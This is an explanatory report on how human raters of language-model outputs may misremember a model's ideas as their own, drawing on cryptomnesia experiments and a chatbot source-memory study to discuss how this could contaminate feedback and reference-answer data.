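# Source misattribution in human raters and contamination of feedback data

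## What does it mean for a rater to mistake a model's content for their own?

Source misattribution is a memory error in which a person remembers content but assigns it to the wrong origin. It matters for AI development because companies train and test language models on human judgements, and the people making them usually read model outputs while they work. Here, a rater is anyone whose judgement of model outputs helps to train or evaluate a model, including labelers, graders, annotators and overseers.

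Suppose that on Monday a rater compares several model answers to a question about recovering a rental deposit. One answer advises the tenant to send the landlord a dated letter with a fourteen-day deadline before going to court. On Friday the same rater is asked to write a "reference answer" on deposit disputes, which graders will use as the standard when they mark future models. The rater recommends a dated letter with a fourteen-day deadline, and would sincerely call the answer original. But part of that standard came from a model, and the file lists only a human author.

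Item memory is remembering that one has met a piece of content before, and source memory is remembering where it came from, for example oneself, another person or an AI. The rater might well recognise Monday's answer on seeing it again but not know whether the fourteen-day deadline came from the model or from years of giving such advice. Source memory is harder than item memory and suffers more from inattention during learning, according to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) measured both in 184 people who had worked out ideas with and without a chatbot. The participants were members of an online panel rather than working raters. A week later, they recognised 86.9% of the items but named the right source for the idea in only 65.8% of cases, on a question with two possible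 answers.

Source monitoring is the process of deciding where a remembered piece of content came from, and source misattribution is an error in that process. The error that matters most here is a rater mistaking a model's content for their own. Psychologists have long studied the same mistake between people, called cryptomnesia or unconscious plagiarism, which occurs when someone offers another person's idea believing it is their own or new.

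### How people work out where a memory came from

The usual explanation is the source-monitoring framework described in *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993). Its central claim is that memories don't include a record of their source, so people have to infer the source from what the memory contains. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a later review of the cryptomnesia experiments, judged this the most plausible account.

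Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*, describe how people infer where a memory came from. Memories of things seen or heard tend to hold more perceptual detail and more information about time and place, while memories of things imagined tend to hold more traces of the mental effort that produced them. Someone who remembers how a sentence looked on the page will conclude that they read it, and someone who remembers struggling to find the words will conclude that they wrote it. But these cues overlap, since some dreams are more vivid than some waking events and some sentences take no effort to write. On this view, the same inference produces both right and wrong answers, with no special mechanism for errors.

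People make most of these judgements quickly, but they reason more slowly and search for further details when a mistake would have consequences for them. Zindulka and colleagues explain that when people remember few distinctive details, they rely on familiarity (how well they seem to know the content) and fluency (how easily it comes to mind). Both are poor guides to authorship, since reading a sentence on Monday can be enough to make it come to mind easily on Friday. People also rely on plausibility. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. A rater could similarly decide that advice must be their own because it fits their training and opinions.

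Rating work seems likely to encourage this error. Johnson and Mitchell list conditions that raise the error rate, including similar material from different sources, divided attention and too little time to judge. Raters often read the model's text and type their own on the same screen, about the same subjects and under the same style guide. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* reports three experiments in which perceptual similarity, distraction and the setting in which people retrieve an idea all affected how readily they mistook others' responses for their own. Nobody asks the rater where a detail such as the fourteen-day deadline came from, and the task of writing a good answer gives the rater little reason to start a slow check of its source. However, this argument extends laboratory findings to the workplace, and experienced raters may learn to recognise a model's phrasing well enough to avoid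 the error.

The traces of mental effort are the most interesting cue, because raters do more than read. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) had groups of four students think up ideas together. The students then wrote down improvements to some of the group's ideas and rated others for how easy they were to imagine and how effective they would be. A week later, they tried to recall only their own contributions. Improving another person's idea made students more likely to list it as their own, while imagining and rating it did not. Perfect and Stark argue that improving an idea resembles having it in the first place, so it leaves the kind of trace that people later read as a sign of authorship.

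If that holds for feedback work, a rater who rewrites a model's answer is more likely to mistake its content for their own than a rater who only scores it, no matter how hard the scorer thinks about it. The two experiments had only 27 and 29 students, but Perfect and Stark report the same pattern across a series of earlier studies.

People misattribute ideas in both directions, so vanity can't explain all of these errors. In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) asked participants to recall either their own ideas or their partner's. Participants more often put their own ideas on the partner's list than the reverse. A rater can therefore also credit the model with their own idea, and someone trying hard to keep model content out of a reference answer might delete independent human judgement.

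### What raters produce and how training uses it

The reference answer is one of several things that raters make:

- Pairwise preferences, which state which of two answers is better, often with a degree ("slightly", "much").
- Scores for a single answer, for instance from 1 to 7 for overall quality.
- Demonstrations, which are model-quality answers that raters write themselves for the system to imitate.
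- Edits, where the rater repairs an answer that a model wrote.
- Critiques that point out what is wrong with an answer.
- Grading criteria, the checklists by which other people or other models will mark answers.
- Debate verdicts, given after two AI systems have argued opposite sides of a question.
- Red-team prompts, which are inputs written to provoke a model into misbehaving.

Raters have the most opportunity to mistake a model's content for their own when the task asks them to supply content, such as a demonstration, critique, criterion, or red-team prompt. A rater who only chooses between two answers adds no text, but may still apply a standard or rely on a supposed fact that they took from a model without remembering the source.

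Much of this material feeds reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from human judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, traditionally on demonstrations. They then collect human preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how much raters would like the answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers use a reward model because people cannot read everything the language model writes during training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT project, in which raters ranked outputs for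 about 33,000 prompts. The last step then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the reward model applied whatever it had learned from the rankings, good or bad, without a person checking each answer.

The Monday-to-Friday case is realistic because the same people often do several of these jobs. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the demonstrations, ranked the outputs and carried out the main evaluations. A few people can also produce much of the data. For *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answered questions with the help of a web browser, 56 contractors supplied demonstrations and comparisons, and just five of them provided about half of the data. In a dataset like that, one person's borrowed idea could affect many examples. None of this shows that anyone in either project misattributed anything.

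Both projects are old for this field, and developers have since handed much of the work to models. Lambert reports that model-written answers have largely replaced human demonstrations, but leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and still need people to establish correct answers for tests. So people still produce reference answers like the one in the opening case. Lambert also describes contracts that deliver preference data in weekly batches, typically over six weeks, with outputs preferably from the same family of models that the data will train. A rater on such a contract could spend weeks reading one model family's patterns of reasoning.

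### Three routes from a model's view to a human label

Friday's reference answer might repeat the fourteen-day deadline for quite different reasons, and only one of them is source misattribution.

A model's draft can influence a rater who has it open on the screen while writing, which this report calls influence in view. This includes anchoring, in which a value or answer seen first pulls later judgements toward it, and over-reliance, in which a rater follows wrong advice from an AI and does worse than they would have alone. Memory plays little part, because the rater can see where the suggestion comes from but still gives it too much weight.

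After weeks of reading AI answers that set deadlines, a rater may come to feel that good legal advice contains one, even when no AI draft is in front of them. This is carry-over, a change in unaided judgement that remains after the AI's advice has been removed. The rater may have no false belief about where the standard came from, and might readily say that they picked it up from the model. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labeling on a rater's own preferences among the field's open questions.

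In source misattribution proper, the rater retrieves the particular advice that the model gave on Monday and believes it was their own idea. This false belief distinguishes misattribution from the other routes. The categories can overlap, since carry-over becomes misattribution if a person absorbs a standard from a model and later forgets having done so. But two checks separate the clear cases. The first is to remove the model's output and see whether the rater's judgement goes back to what it was. If it does, the influence depended on having the output in view. If the judgement stays changed, the second check is to ask the rater where the idea came from.

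A reward model receives a prompt, some answers and a label, and the label looks the same whether the rater relied on a visible draft, applied an acquired preference or misremembered the source. A developer who reads the finished reference answer cannot tell these cases apart either.

Anyone trying to fix the problem still needs these distinctions, because the remedies differ. Hiding the model's draft until the rater has committed to an answer addresses influence from a draft in view, but in later tasks there may be no draft to hide. Telling raters which ideas came from the model should do little against carry-over, because they may already know and simply agree with the model now. Bringing in people who have not spent weeks with the system makes more sense. For source misattribution, telling raters to avoid the model's ideas only works for ideas they recognise as the model's. A log of what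 each rater has read avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on anyone's memory.

### Contamination

Contamination, as used here, is the part of a human label that is due to exposure to a model's view and would be absent in an unexposed rater. Exposure means having seen a model's output, label or explanation before giving a judgement. (Machine-learning researchers also use "contamination" for test questions that leak into a model's training data, which is a separate problem.)

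Y(1) is the label a rater gives after exposure, and Y(0) is the label the same rater would have given without it. Contamination is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both labels for one rater and one question, because a person cannot unread an answer. Researchers can instead assign raters to the two conditions at random and compare the averages. In an invented example, 60 of 100 exposed raters and 35 of 100 unexposed raters put the fourteen-day deadline in their reference answer, so the estimated contamination is 25 percentage points. The 35 unexposed raters arrived at the model's advice without its help, which is why a resemblance between a human label and a model's output does not prove contamination by itself. Even a good experiment does not reveal which of the 60 exposed raters would have written something else without exposure.

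High agreement among raters does not rule out contamination, because people who have all absorbed the same model's view will agree with one another. In the InstructGPT project, the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. This difference does not suggest contamination, but the comparison is a weak test because the second group had not gone through the same screening and was also judging model outputs.

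Raters who give preference labels have to read both answers, so an "unexposed" rater is one who has seen no other model content, such as an AI's verdict on the pair, its explanation, or outputs from earlier sessions. Studies can define exposure as seeing any of these, so their numbers are not interchangeable.

Exposure can also teach a rater something true. If a fourteen-day deadline is sound advice and the rater did not know it, Monday's reading improves Friday's answer. The answer still counts as contaminated, because the definition depends on where a label came from, not on whether it is right. Determining whether exposure helped or harmed requires checking both groups against an independently established answer.

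How much it matters that a rater borrowed a true idea from a model depends on what the label is for. A demonstration only needs to be good, because a model can imitate good advice whoever thought of it. A reference answer is also used to catch the model's mistakes. When a grader finds that the model's answer matches the reference, the match looks like confirmation from an independent human. In the deposit case, however, the model's advice is partly being compared with itself, so a wrong deadline would also have earned full marks.

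## How often do people claim other people's ideas as their own in experiments?

When people try to list only the ideas they contributed to a joint session, about 6% of the ideas they list a day later came from someone else, and about 13% after a week. Hollins and colleagues measured these rates with everyday categories such as fruit and furniture. For ideas that people have tried to improve in the meantime, the rate can reach about 40%. These rates depend a good deal on the task and on how researchers count, and some of the apparent borrowing is coincidence.

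### The three-stage experiment

Most of this research follows a design that Alan Brown and Dana Murphy of Southern Methodist University published in 1989. Groups of four students took turns naming members of a category. Each student then tried to recall only the examples they had given, and finally to think of further examples that nobody in the group had mentioned. Someone who lists another person's idea in the recall task makes a recall-own error, while offering an idea they have already heard as new is a generate-new error.

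According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), Brown and Murphy's participants attributed other people's ideas to themselves in 3 to 9% of cases. The rate was highest when participants were trying to give new examples.

Some accounts of the same research give much higher figures. The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014) quotes the psychologist Ronald Kellogg, who reported that 75% of participants made at least one recall-own error and 70% made at least one generate-new error. These figures are compatible with the lower ones because they are percentages of participants rather than of answers. Someone with an 8% chance of error on each of sixteen answers has about a 74% chance of making at least one error.

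Kellogg added that students rarely repeated their own earlier examples as new ones, and that nearly all the examples they repeated had first come from other students. Part of that imbalance comes from the design, since the other students in a group of four supply three quarters of the examples.

### How much of it is coincidence?

A student who hears someone say "apple" and later writes "apple" on their own list may have confused the source, or may have written it because it is a common answer when people need a fruit. To find out how often people give matching answers without hearing them first, Brown and Murphy gave the final tests to people who had never taken part in a group session, and scored their answers as if they had. Lange and Hollins (2017), in *Simulating performance in unconscious plagiarism*, note that these people still made many "source errors". This group plays the same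 role as the unexposed raters in the definition of contamination, because their answers match someone else's without any influence.

Brown and Murphy's real participants made more errors than this baseline in both tasks, and Hollins and colleagues list about a dozen later papers with the same pattern. So memory does contribute to these errors, but the raw percentages overstate how much, because some of the answers would have matched anyway.

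Lange and Hollins estimated what guessing alone would produce. They had pairs of people take turns forming shapes, such as letters, with their bodies. The next day, each person tried to repeat either their own actions or their partner's, and 37 people completed both sessions. Lange and Hollins then simulated participants who remembered nothing and drew from all the actions that anyone had made for a shape, with common actions more likely to be drawn. These simulated participants made roughly as many source errors as the real ones, but the simulation did not reproduce the number of correct answers or the number of actions that neither partner had performed.

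The simulation fitted the recall-own results well once Lange and Hollins gave it some memory for a person's own actions. For people recalling their partner's actions, it came close only when the guessers chose from an unrealistically small set of actions. Lange and Hollins conclude that guessing does not fully explain the errors. However, in the recall-own task, someone who remembers their own actions fairly well and fills the gaps with whatever comes to mind easily would make about as many errors as real people do. The number of recall-own errors is therefore weak evidence that people hold a firm false belief about each item.

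*In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism* (Tenpenny, Keriazakos and colleagues, 1998) raises a more serious doubt, suggesting that unconscious plagiarism may be rare when people are really trying to be original. The researchers asked participants for truly original material, and gave them made-up examples for some categories and real ones for others. Participants repeated the real examples more often than chance would predict, but did not repeat the made-up ones. They had still taken in the made-up examples, which were easier to identify in a later perceptual test because participants had read them.

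This is reassuring for tasks that require invention, but less so for a rater writing a reference answer on rental deposits. The rater wants to give sound, familiar advice, so the task is closer to naming a real fruit than to making one up.

The way the early experiments collected answers is also a problem. Brown and Murphy required participants to recall as many items as they had originally given. Hollins and colleagues object that people may then fill the last blanks with answers they doubt are their own, or even know are someone else's. Later researchers have mostly let participants stop when they run out of answers, and the 6% and 13% at the start of this section come from such experiments.

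### A computer partner and a longer wait

Participants in Marsh and Bower's *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) took turns with a "computer partner" finding words in four puzzles. They then tried to recall the words they had found and to find new ones. Marsh and Bower observed substantially more plagiarism than Brown and Murphy had.

The comparison can't show that people borrow more readily from machines, because Marsh and Bower changed the task as well as the partner. A puzzle also contains a limited number of words, so someone looking for a new one may well repeat one that has already been found. The partner was a 1993 program that supplied words, which makes the study a precedent for experiments with AI partners rather than an early version of them.

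Marsh and Bower also found that the length of the delay before the test affected plagiarism. Hollins and colleagues cite Brown and Halliday (1991) as another experiment in which a longer delay increased source errors. In their own experiment, pairs of participants gave eight examples each for eight categories, then came back after one day and again after seven. Among the 20 people who had to recall their own examples, the partner's examples made up 5.7% of the answers after a day and 13.4% after a week.

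In a further experiment, Hollins and colleagues asked people to write down everything that came to mind, with their own ideas in one column and anything else in another. After a day, people recalling their own ideas thought of about 35 of their partner's ideas on average and listed fewer than three as their own. After a week, they thought of fewer, about 29, but listed more than eight as their own. Based on these averages, the share of the partner's ideas that people listed as their own rose from about 8% to about 29%.

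So the delay made people worse at rejecting the partner's ideas that came to mind, rather than bringing more of them to mind. A rater who can easily tell that an idea came from model output they read the day before may no longer be able to tell a week later.

### Improving someone else's idea

People work on most of the ideas they borrow in real life, but experiments with word lists leave this step out. Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, added it to Brown and Murphy's design. After a group had produced creative ideas, participants imagined and rated a quarter of them, wrote improvements to another quarter and heard a third quarter again. The rest served as a comparison. A week later, participants made more recall-own errors with the ideas they had improved, but not with the ideas they had imagined.

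In their 2012 experiments, Perfect and Stark also varied whom the improvements were for. Students wrote three improvements to each idea, either for themselves or for someone aged 65 or over. The ideas were new uses for objects such as a brick or a paperclip in one experiment, and suggestions for improving university and city life in the other. The table shows what share of the ideas students listed as their own came from someone else.

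| What the student had done with the idea | Uses for objects | University and city life |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing further | 15.6% | 26.8% |
| Imagined it and rated it | 15.6% | 21.7% |
| Improved it for their own use | 36.6% | 41.5% |
| Improved it for an older person | 36.2% | 41.1% |

These percentages are shares of the ideas that students wrote down, which were few. In the experiment with objects, each student improved 12 of the other students' ideas for their own use and later claimed only about 1.4 of them. They claimed about 0.3 of the 12 ideas that they had done nothing with. Improving ideas therefore raised the number claimed about fivefold, but the percentages rose less because it also helped students to remember more of their own ideas.

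Perfect and Stark report that in their earlier studies, improving ideas once could triple the usual rate of plagiarism, and improving them twice could produce up to 13 times as many plagiarised ideas. Repetition alone doesn't have this effect. In Stark's 2005 thesis, *The Effects of Idea Elaboration on Unconscious Plagiarism*, participants who imagined ideas again three days later plagiarised no more than before.

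The added detail in an improved idea does not seem to explain why people who improve someone else's idea later claim it as their own. Perfect and Stark had people imagine ideas that someone else had already improved, and found no increase in these errors.

Perfect and Stark also tested whether people claim ideas they have improved because those ideas seem better. They told students that judges had graded their ideas, although the grades were arbitrary. Students made more recall-own errors, in which they recalled someone else's idea as their own, with ideas they had improved more often, whatever the grade. The 2012 experiments ruled out personal relevance as the cause, since improving an idea for an older stranger led to as many of these errors as improving it for oneself.

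The remaining explanation is the one in the previous section, that improving an idea leaves much the same trace in memory as coming up with it. A rater who fixes three weak points in a model's answer has done almost exactly what these students did, though nobody in these experiments was a rater.

### Partners, distraction and trusted sources

Other conditions matter too, although there is less evidence for them. Landau and Marsh (1997), in *Monitoring source in an unconscious plagiarism paradigm*, made a participant's solutions harder to distinguish from a partner's in one experiment and easier in another. When recalling their own solutions, participants mistakenly included more of their partner's when the two were harder to distinguish and fewer when they were easier. Errors in giving new solutions did not change in either experiment.

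In *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini found that participants claimed more of a partner's ideas as their own when the partner was the same sex. They also made this error more often when they recalled the ideas alone than when the partner was in the room, and when they were distracted.

Attention may also explain some differences between people. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* (Sinha, Singh and Kumar, 2009) summarises a study by McCabe and colleagues in which older adults made more errors of both kinds than younger ones. Differences in working memory and memory for events accounted for the age gap in generate-new errors. Perfect and three colleagues later found no such age difference in free recall, so age is probably a poor guide to who will make these mistakes.

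In *The credibility of a source influences the rate of unconscious plagiarism*, Bink, Marsh and colleagues (1999) showed participants ideas for reducing traffic accidents, attributed either to traffic planners or to first-year college students. When participants were later asked for new ideas, they repeated more of the planners' ideas than the students', although they were no better at recalling the planners' ideas or identifying their source. The difference in repetition disappeared in a third experiment, in which participants had thought through the implications of each idea when they first read it.

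Cook (2002), in *How Evaluations of Recent Experience Constrain Creative Activities*, found a related effect in drawings by 193 students. Some students designed toys after seeing the same example toys, which Cook attributed to an expert toy designer for one group and to a chef with no knowledge of toys for another. Other students designed creatures for another planet after seeing example creatures with a similar cover story. Cook told everyone not to copy, but students who believed the examples came from experts included more of the features the examples shared, such as a ball or an electronic part. This is weaker evidence of a memory error, since a student might knowingly use a feature because an expert had thought it worth including.

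*Source Credibility and Idea Improvement Have Independent Effects on Unconscious Plagiarism Errors* (Perfect, Field and Jones, 2009) describes an experiment in which participants worked with a partner who was secretly part of the research team and claimed to be an expert in one of two topics. Belief in the partner's expertise affected how often participants repeated the partner's ideas when asked for new ones (generate-new errors), but not how often they recalled the partner's ideas as their own (recall-own errors). Improving the partner's ideas increased recall-own errors but did not affect generate-new errors. These results suggest that raters who regard a model as an expert will repeat more of its ideas when asked for new ones, but may not be more likely to remember its ideas as their own.

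### Why the two errors have different causes

Marsh and Bower proposed that people judge novelty and ownership by how strong a memory feels. On average, a person's own ideas leave the strongest memories, their partner's ideas leave weaker ones, and ideas nobody has mentioned are weakest. Hollins and colleagues describe the model as a scale with two thresholds. Ideas below the lower threshold seem new, those above the upper threshold seem to be the person's own, and those in between seem to be the partner's.

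The words people plagiarise may be ones that left unusually strong memories. Marsh and Landau (1995) found some support for this when they asked people to decide as fast as possible whether strings of letters were real words. People responded more quickly to the words they would later plagiarise.

The model implies that anything that strengthens the memory of a partner's idea should push it towards the upper threshold and make people more likely to claim it. But imagining ideas helps people recall their own about as much as improving them does, without increasing recall-own errors, so strength alone can't explain the results.

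Landau and Marsh explain the difference by the information people need from memory in each task. A person giving a new idea only has to notice whether a candidate is familiar. When people recall their own ideas, all the candidates are familiar, so familiarity is of little use and they need details about where each idea came from.

Perfect and Stark's results fit this account. In their experiment with objects, students asked for new ideas repeated an average of 1.2 ideas they had done nothing with and 0.5 they had imagined. They also repeated improved ideas less often than untouched ones. Any further work on an idea made it easier to recognise as old. The second experiment showed no reliable difference, but improving ideas did not increase these errors in either experiment.

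Editing a model's answer could therefore make a rater quicker to notice that an idea is not new, but also more likely to misremember it as their own. A team that only checks whether its raters repeat model outputs when asked for new material could conclude that editing protects them, and miss the increase in false ownership.

### What happens when researchers ask about the source?

When remembering takes a lot of effort, people may not consider where an idea came from at all, a possibility that Hollins and colleagues attribute to Marsh, Landau and Hicks (1997). If this were the only reason people claim others' ideas as their own, asking them directly about the source would prevent the error.

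Hollins and colleagues gave people a sheet with one column for their own ideas and another for their partner's, so they had to choose a source for everything they wrote down. The partner's ideas still made up 6.1% of the "own" column after a day and 12.1% after a week, almost the same as when people had listed only their own ideas. This comparison is between separate experiments with about 20 people each, so it could miss a modest benefit from the two-column sheet.

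The sheet seemed to help more with the opposite mistake, crediting one's own ideas to a partner. After a week, people's own ideas made up 19.4% of the partner column, compared with 30.6% when other participants had listed only their partner's ideas. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, another study by Hollins and colleagues found that recalling ideas from both sources at once also removed the effect of having a similar partner.

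According to Sinha and colleagues, Stark and Perfect (2007) replaced the recall task with direct questions about the source of each idea, and participants still claimed other people's ideas more often when they had improved them. Stark's thesis describes the same result after participants improved ideas repeatedly. Stark and colleagues had also offered participants money to avoid plagiarism, but the pattern of errors stayed the same.

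The likely reason is that a question about an idea's source only makes people consult their memory, which helps if it holds good information they had overlooked. Someone who has improved an idea remembers doing creative work on it, and trying harder to remember may only bring back more of that work. These are laboratory results about memory, so they don't establish whether source questions are useful in a rater's job.

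### Errors in the other direction

The standard experiment asks participants to recall only their own ideas. This shows when they claim a partner's idea, but if one of their own is missing, researchers can't tell whether they forgot it or credited it to the partner. Hollins and colleagues therefore also asked participants to recall their partner's ideas, and found that crediting their own ideas to the partner was the more common error. In one experiment, participants' own ideas made up 17.4% of their lists of the partner's ideas after a few minutes. In another, they made up 16.3% after a day and 30.6% after a week.

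People's apparent generosity in crediting their own ideas to others came largely from how the errors were counted. A person's own ideas come to mind more easily, so they are more likely to intrude when the person tries to remember someone else's. Hollins and colleagues therefore also counted errors by each idea's true source. After a week, participants who recalled ideas from both sources had misattributed 17.2% of their own recalled ideas and 22.1% of their partner's, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

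People seem to credit others with ideas they barely remember. Participants in the same research often listed ideas that neither person had mentioned as their partner's, and did so far more than they listed such ideas as their own. Psychologists call this the "it had to be you" effect. Crediting someone else makes sense as a rule of thumb, since people expect to remember their own ideas better.

Marsh, Landau and Hicks found that people in larger groups, who had contributed a smaller share of the ideas, claimed fewer of other people's ideas and credited more of their own to others. A rater who has read hundreds of model answers and written only a few might therefore tend to credit the model when unsure where an idea came from.

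In the experiment by Perfect, Field and Jones, when nobody had improved the ideas, participants credited their own ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's ideas as their own. For ideas the participants had improved, the pattern reversed. This suggests that a rater who only reads model answers may be more likely to give the model too much credit, while a rater who edits them may be more likely to give it too little. However, this is a single experiment, and Hollins and colleagues warn against firm conclusions because the partner's claimed expertise may have complicated the results.

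### From word lists to rating work

The 13% error rate is not an estimate of the share of a rater's reference answers that came from a model. Participants in these experiments had explicit instructions to leave out other people's ideas. A rater usually has instructions to write a good answer, and might knowingly reuse something from a model. That would add model content to the data without any failure of memory.

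The materials differ as well. A single word such as "chair" gives people little to remember it by, while a paragraph of legal advice may have a recognisable style or an odd detail that points to its source. This could make raters more accurate than the students. But raters read far more text, and much of it is similar. The kind of material may matter even within the laboratory. Rainsford (2017), in a doctoral thesis on music, argues that reminders of context that protect people from plagiarism in verbal tasks may not work when they have absorbed a melody through exposure.

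According to Kellogg, Brown and Murphy's participants plagiarised more in written tasks than in spoken ones. He left open what would happen if people had read the ideas instead of hearing them. Both points matter for raters, who mostly read and type.

Paying students to be careful did not remove the effect of improving someone else's idea, which weakens the objection that students lose nothing by making a mistake. But a rater whose job depends on original work has a stronger incentive to be careful than these students did, and might keep notes or check earlier tasks, which the students could not do.

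These experiments all measured whether people knew who had thought of a word, a solution or an action. The largest gap is that none tested whether people knew who had first judged one answer better than another. The results therefore apply more directly to raters who write content than to raters who only choose between two answers.

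## Do people remember which ideas and sentences came from an AI?

In an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people who had put a chatbot's ideas into their own words claimed most of those ideas as their own a week later. When the chatbot had also supplied the wording, they usually remembered that it had helped. The experiment is the closest counterpart to the studies of unconscious plagiarism, with an AI in place of the human partner.

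### What the participants did

Each participant worked on eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans or how a company could help its staff spot scam emails. They entered five ideas of one to three words for each problem, and then a sentence explaining each of the 40 ideas. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in every combination, so they sometimes explained a chatbot's idea themselves or had the chatbot explain one of their own.

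In the steps with AI, participants had to paste text from the chatbot and could edit it only by deleting parts. In the steps without AI, the software locked the chatbot and blocked pasting.

About six days later, participants saw 60 sentences, each with the problem it addressed. Forty were from their own first session and 20 were new. For each sentence, participants said whether they remembered working on that solution. If they did, they chose between "on my own" and "with AI support", once for the underlying idea and once for the sentence. The short version of the idea did not appear again. Only 18 of the 184 participants had guessed that the second session would test their memory of the first, so few had any reason to keep notes.

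### Who gets the credit for an idea?

The table shows how often people named the right source in each combination, as estimated by a statistical model that allows for differences between participants.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
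| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The question had only two answers, so anyone who got the source of an AI idea wrong was claiming the idea as their own. When people had written the sentence themselves, they claimed about 62% of the AI's ideas, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Zindulka and colleagues also express this result as a 95% drop in the odds of a correct answer, from about 12 right answers for every wrong one to about 0.6. About 38% of the answers were still right.

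People also made the opposite mistake, answering "with AI support" for 36.0% of their own ideas when the AI had written the sentence. They gave the same answer for 37.7% of the AI's ideas when they had written the sentence themselves. So when the person and the AI had each done one of the two steps, people's answers barely distinguished the AI's ideas from their own. The source of the sentence affected their beliefs about where the idea came from roughly as much as the idea's real source did.

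Of these four cases, a rater would be least likely to remember the source after restating a point from a model's answer in a reference answer, and more likely to remember it after pasting in the model's whole paragraph.

### Sentences are easier, partly because they have a style

People did much better with the sentences, naming the right source at least 79% of the time in every combination. However, the sentence was on the screen during the test, and 58.2% of participants said they had used clues such as tone, grammar, length or British spelling. They could have got some answers right by recognising a chatbot's style, without remembering the source.

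Zindulka and colleagues reply that people who try to identify AI-written text are usually right only 50 to 55% of the time, far less often than their participants. But they also cite Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), who found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing detect AI text accurately. Three quarters of Zindulka's participants used AI tools at least several times a week, so style may explain more of their success than the researchers suggest. Recognizing AI style wouldn't help a rater who has reworded a model's idea, because the rewording removes that style.

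### Confidence gives little warning

Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Their confidence about the source of an idea averaged 85 when they had worked entirely alone and about 80 in the three combinations that involved AI, although their accuracy was much lower in those combinations.

When people had done everything themselves, they were about 10.6 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. For AI ideas that they had written up, the difference was 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Asking raters how sure they are that an idea is their own would therefore do little to identify false claims. Confidence was more useful for sentences, where people were between 5.5 and 11 points more confident when they were right.

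Participants also estimated their overall accuracy at the end, and overestimated it by an average of 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers asked what percentage of the ideas participants had assigned correctly, but their score also counted failures to recognise old sentences and to reject new ones. Participants may not have had those mistakes in mind when they answered.

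### How much was memory and how much was guessing?

With two possible answers, people can often be right by luck. Zindulka and colleagues estimated how often this happened with a multinomial processing tree, a model that treats each answer as the end of a path with several forks. The researchers estimate how often people take each branch by finding the rates that best reproduce all the answers. For ideas, the path has three forks:

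1. The person either recognises the solution or doesn't. The estimated rate of recognition was 86%.
2. A person who recognises it either remembers the source of the idea or doesn't. People remembered it 39% of the time.
3. A person who doesn't remember the source guesses. They guessed "with AI support" 43% of the time and "on my own" 57% of the time.

The 20 new sentences help to estimate these rates. Nobody has a real memory of them, so anyone who claims to recognise one has to guess its source.

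If people saw solutions based on 1,000 ideas from an AI, they would recognise 860 at these rates and remember the source of about 335. They would guess the source of the other 525, crediting about 226 to the AI and claiming about 299 as their own. About 40% of their correct attributions would therefore be lucky guesses.

For sentences, people remembered the source 62% of the time, and when they had to guess, they chose the AI 60% of the time. People who don't remember the source tend to treat ideas as their own and sentences as the AI's. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that an idea without wording resembles a person's own thoughts, while a fluent sentence resembles what a chatbot writes. In the older experiments, people tended to credit a human partner with ideas they barely remembered, but here they tended to credit the AI with barely remembered sentences and not with ideas.

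The tree does not fully account for the most striking result, the 37.7% accuracy for AI ideas that people had written up. In the tree, people who recognise an AI idea either remember its source correctly or guess "with AI support" 43% of the time, so their accuracy could never fall below 43%. The tree uses one set of rates for all ideas, whoever wrote the sentence, and Zindulka and colleagues warn that its estimates describe average behaviour rather than individual items. They had also tried to model ideas and sentences together, but that version could not reproduce how closely people's two answers about the same solution were linked.

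People may have guessed "on my own" more often when the sentence was theirs, or they may have had a false memory of thinking of the idea, which the tree leaves out. Their confidence was about 80 out of 100 whether they were right or wrong, which looks more like belief than guessing but doesn't settle which explanation is correct.

### Is this the improvement effect?

People who wrote a sentence about a chatbot's idea made the same kind of mistake as Perfect and Stark's students, who had improved another student's idea. The two tasks are much alike, so the creative work may be the cause here too.

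But the experiment can't separate that explanation from a simpler one. Participants saw their own sentence during the test, and may have reasoned that an idea in their own words was probably theirs. When the AI had written the sentence, they saw the AI's wording instead. So who wrote the sentence affected both the work participants did in the first session and the clue they had in the second. Showing only the original keywords during the test would have separated the two explanations, as would including AI ideas that nobody had worked on further.

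The 62% also should not be used to estimate how much of a rater's writing comes from models. It is a share of the AI ideas that people recognised when they saw the solution again. Perfect and Stark's students had to recall ideas without a prompt, and they claimed as their own a much smaller share of the ideas they had improved. A rater writing a new reference answer is more like those students, because nobody shows the rater a list of earlier ideas.

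### What would change with working raters

Requiring participants to copy and paste gave a clear record of each step, but it made the experiment unlike ordinary work. People might remember pasting because it is a distinctive action. Raters often type and edit around a model's words, which could leave them with fewer clues about which words were the model's. But a rater who works with the same material for weeks has more chances to learn what a model typically suggests.

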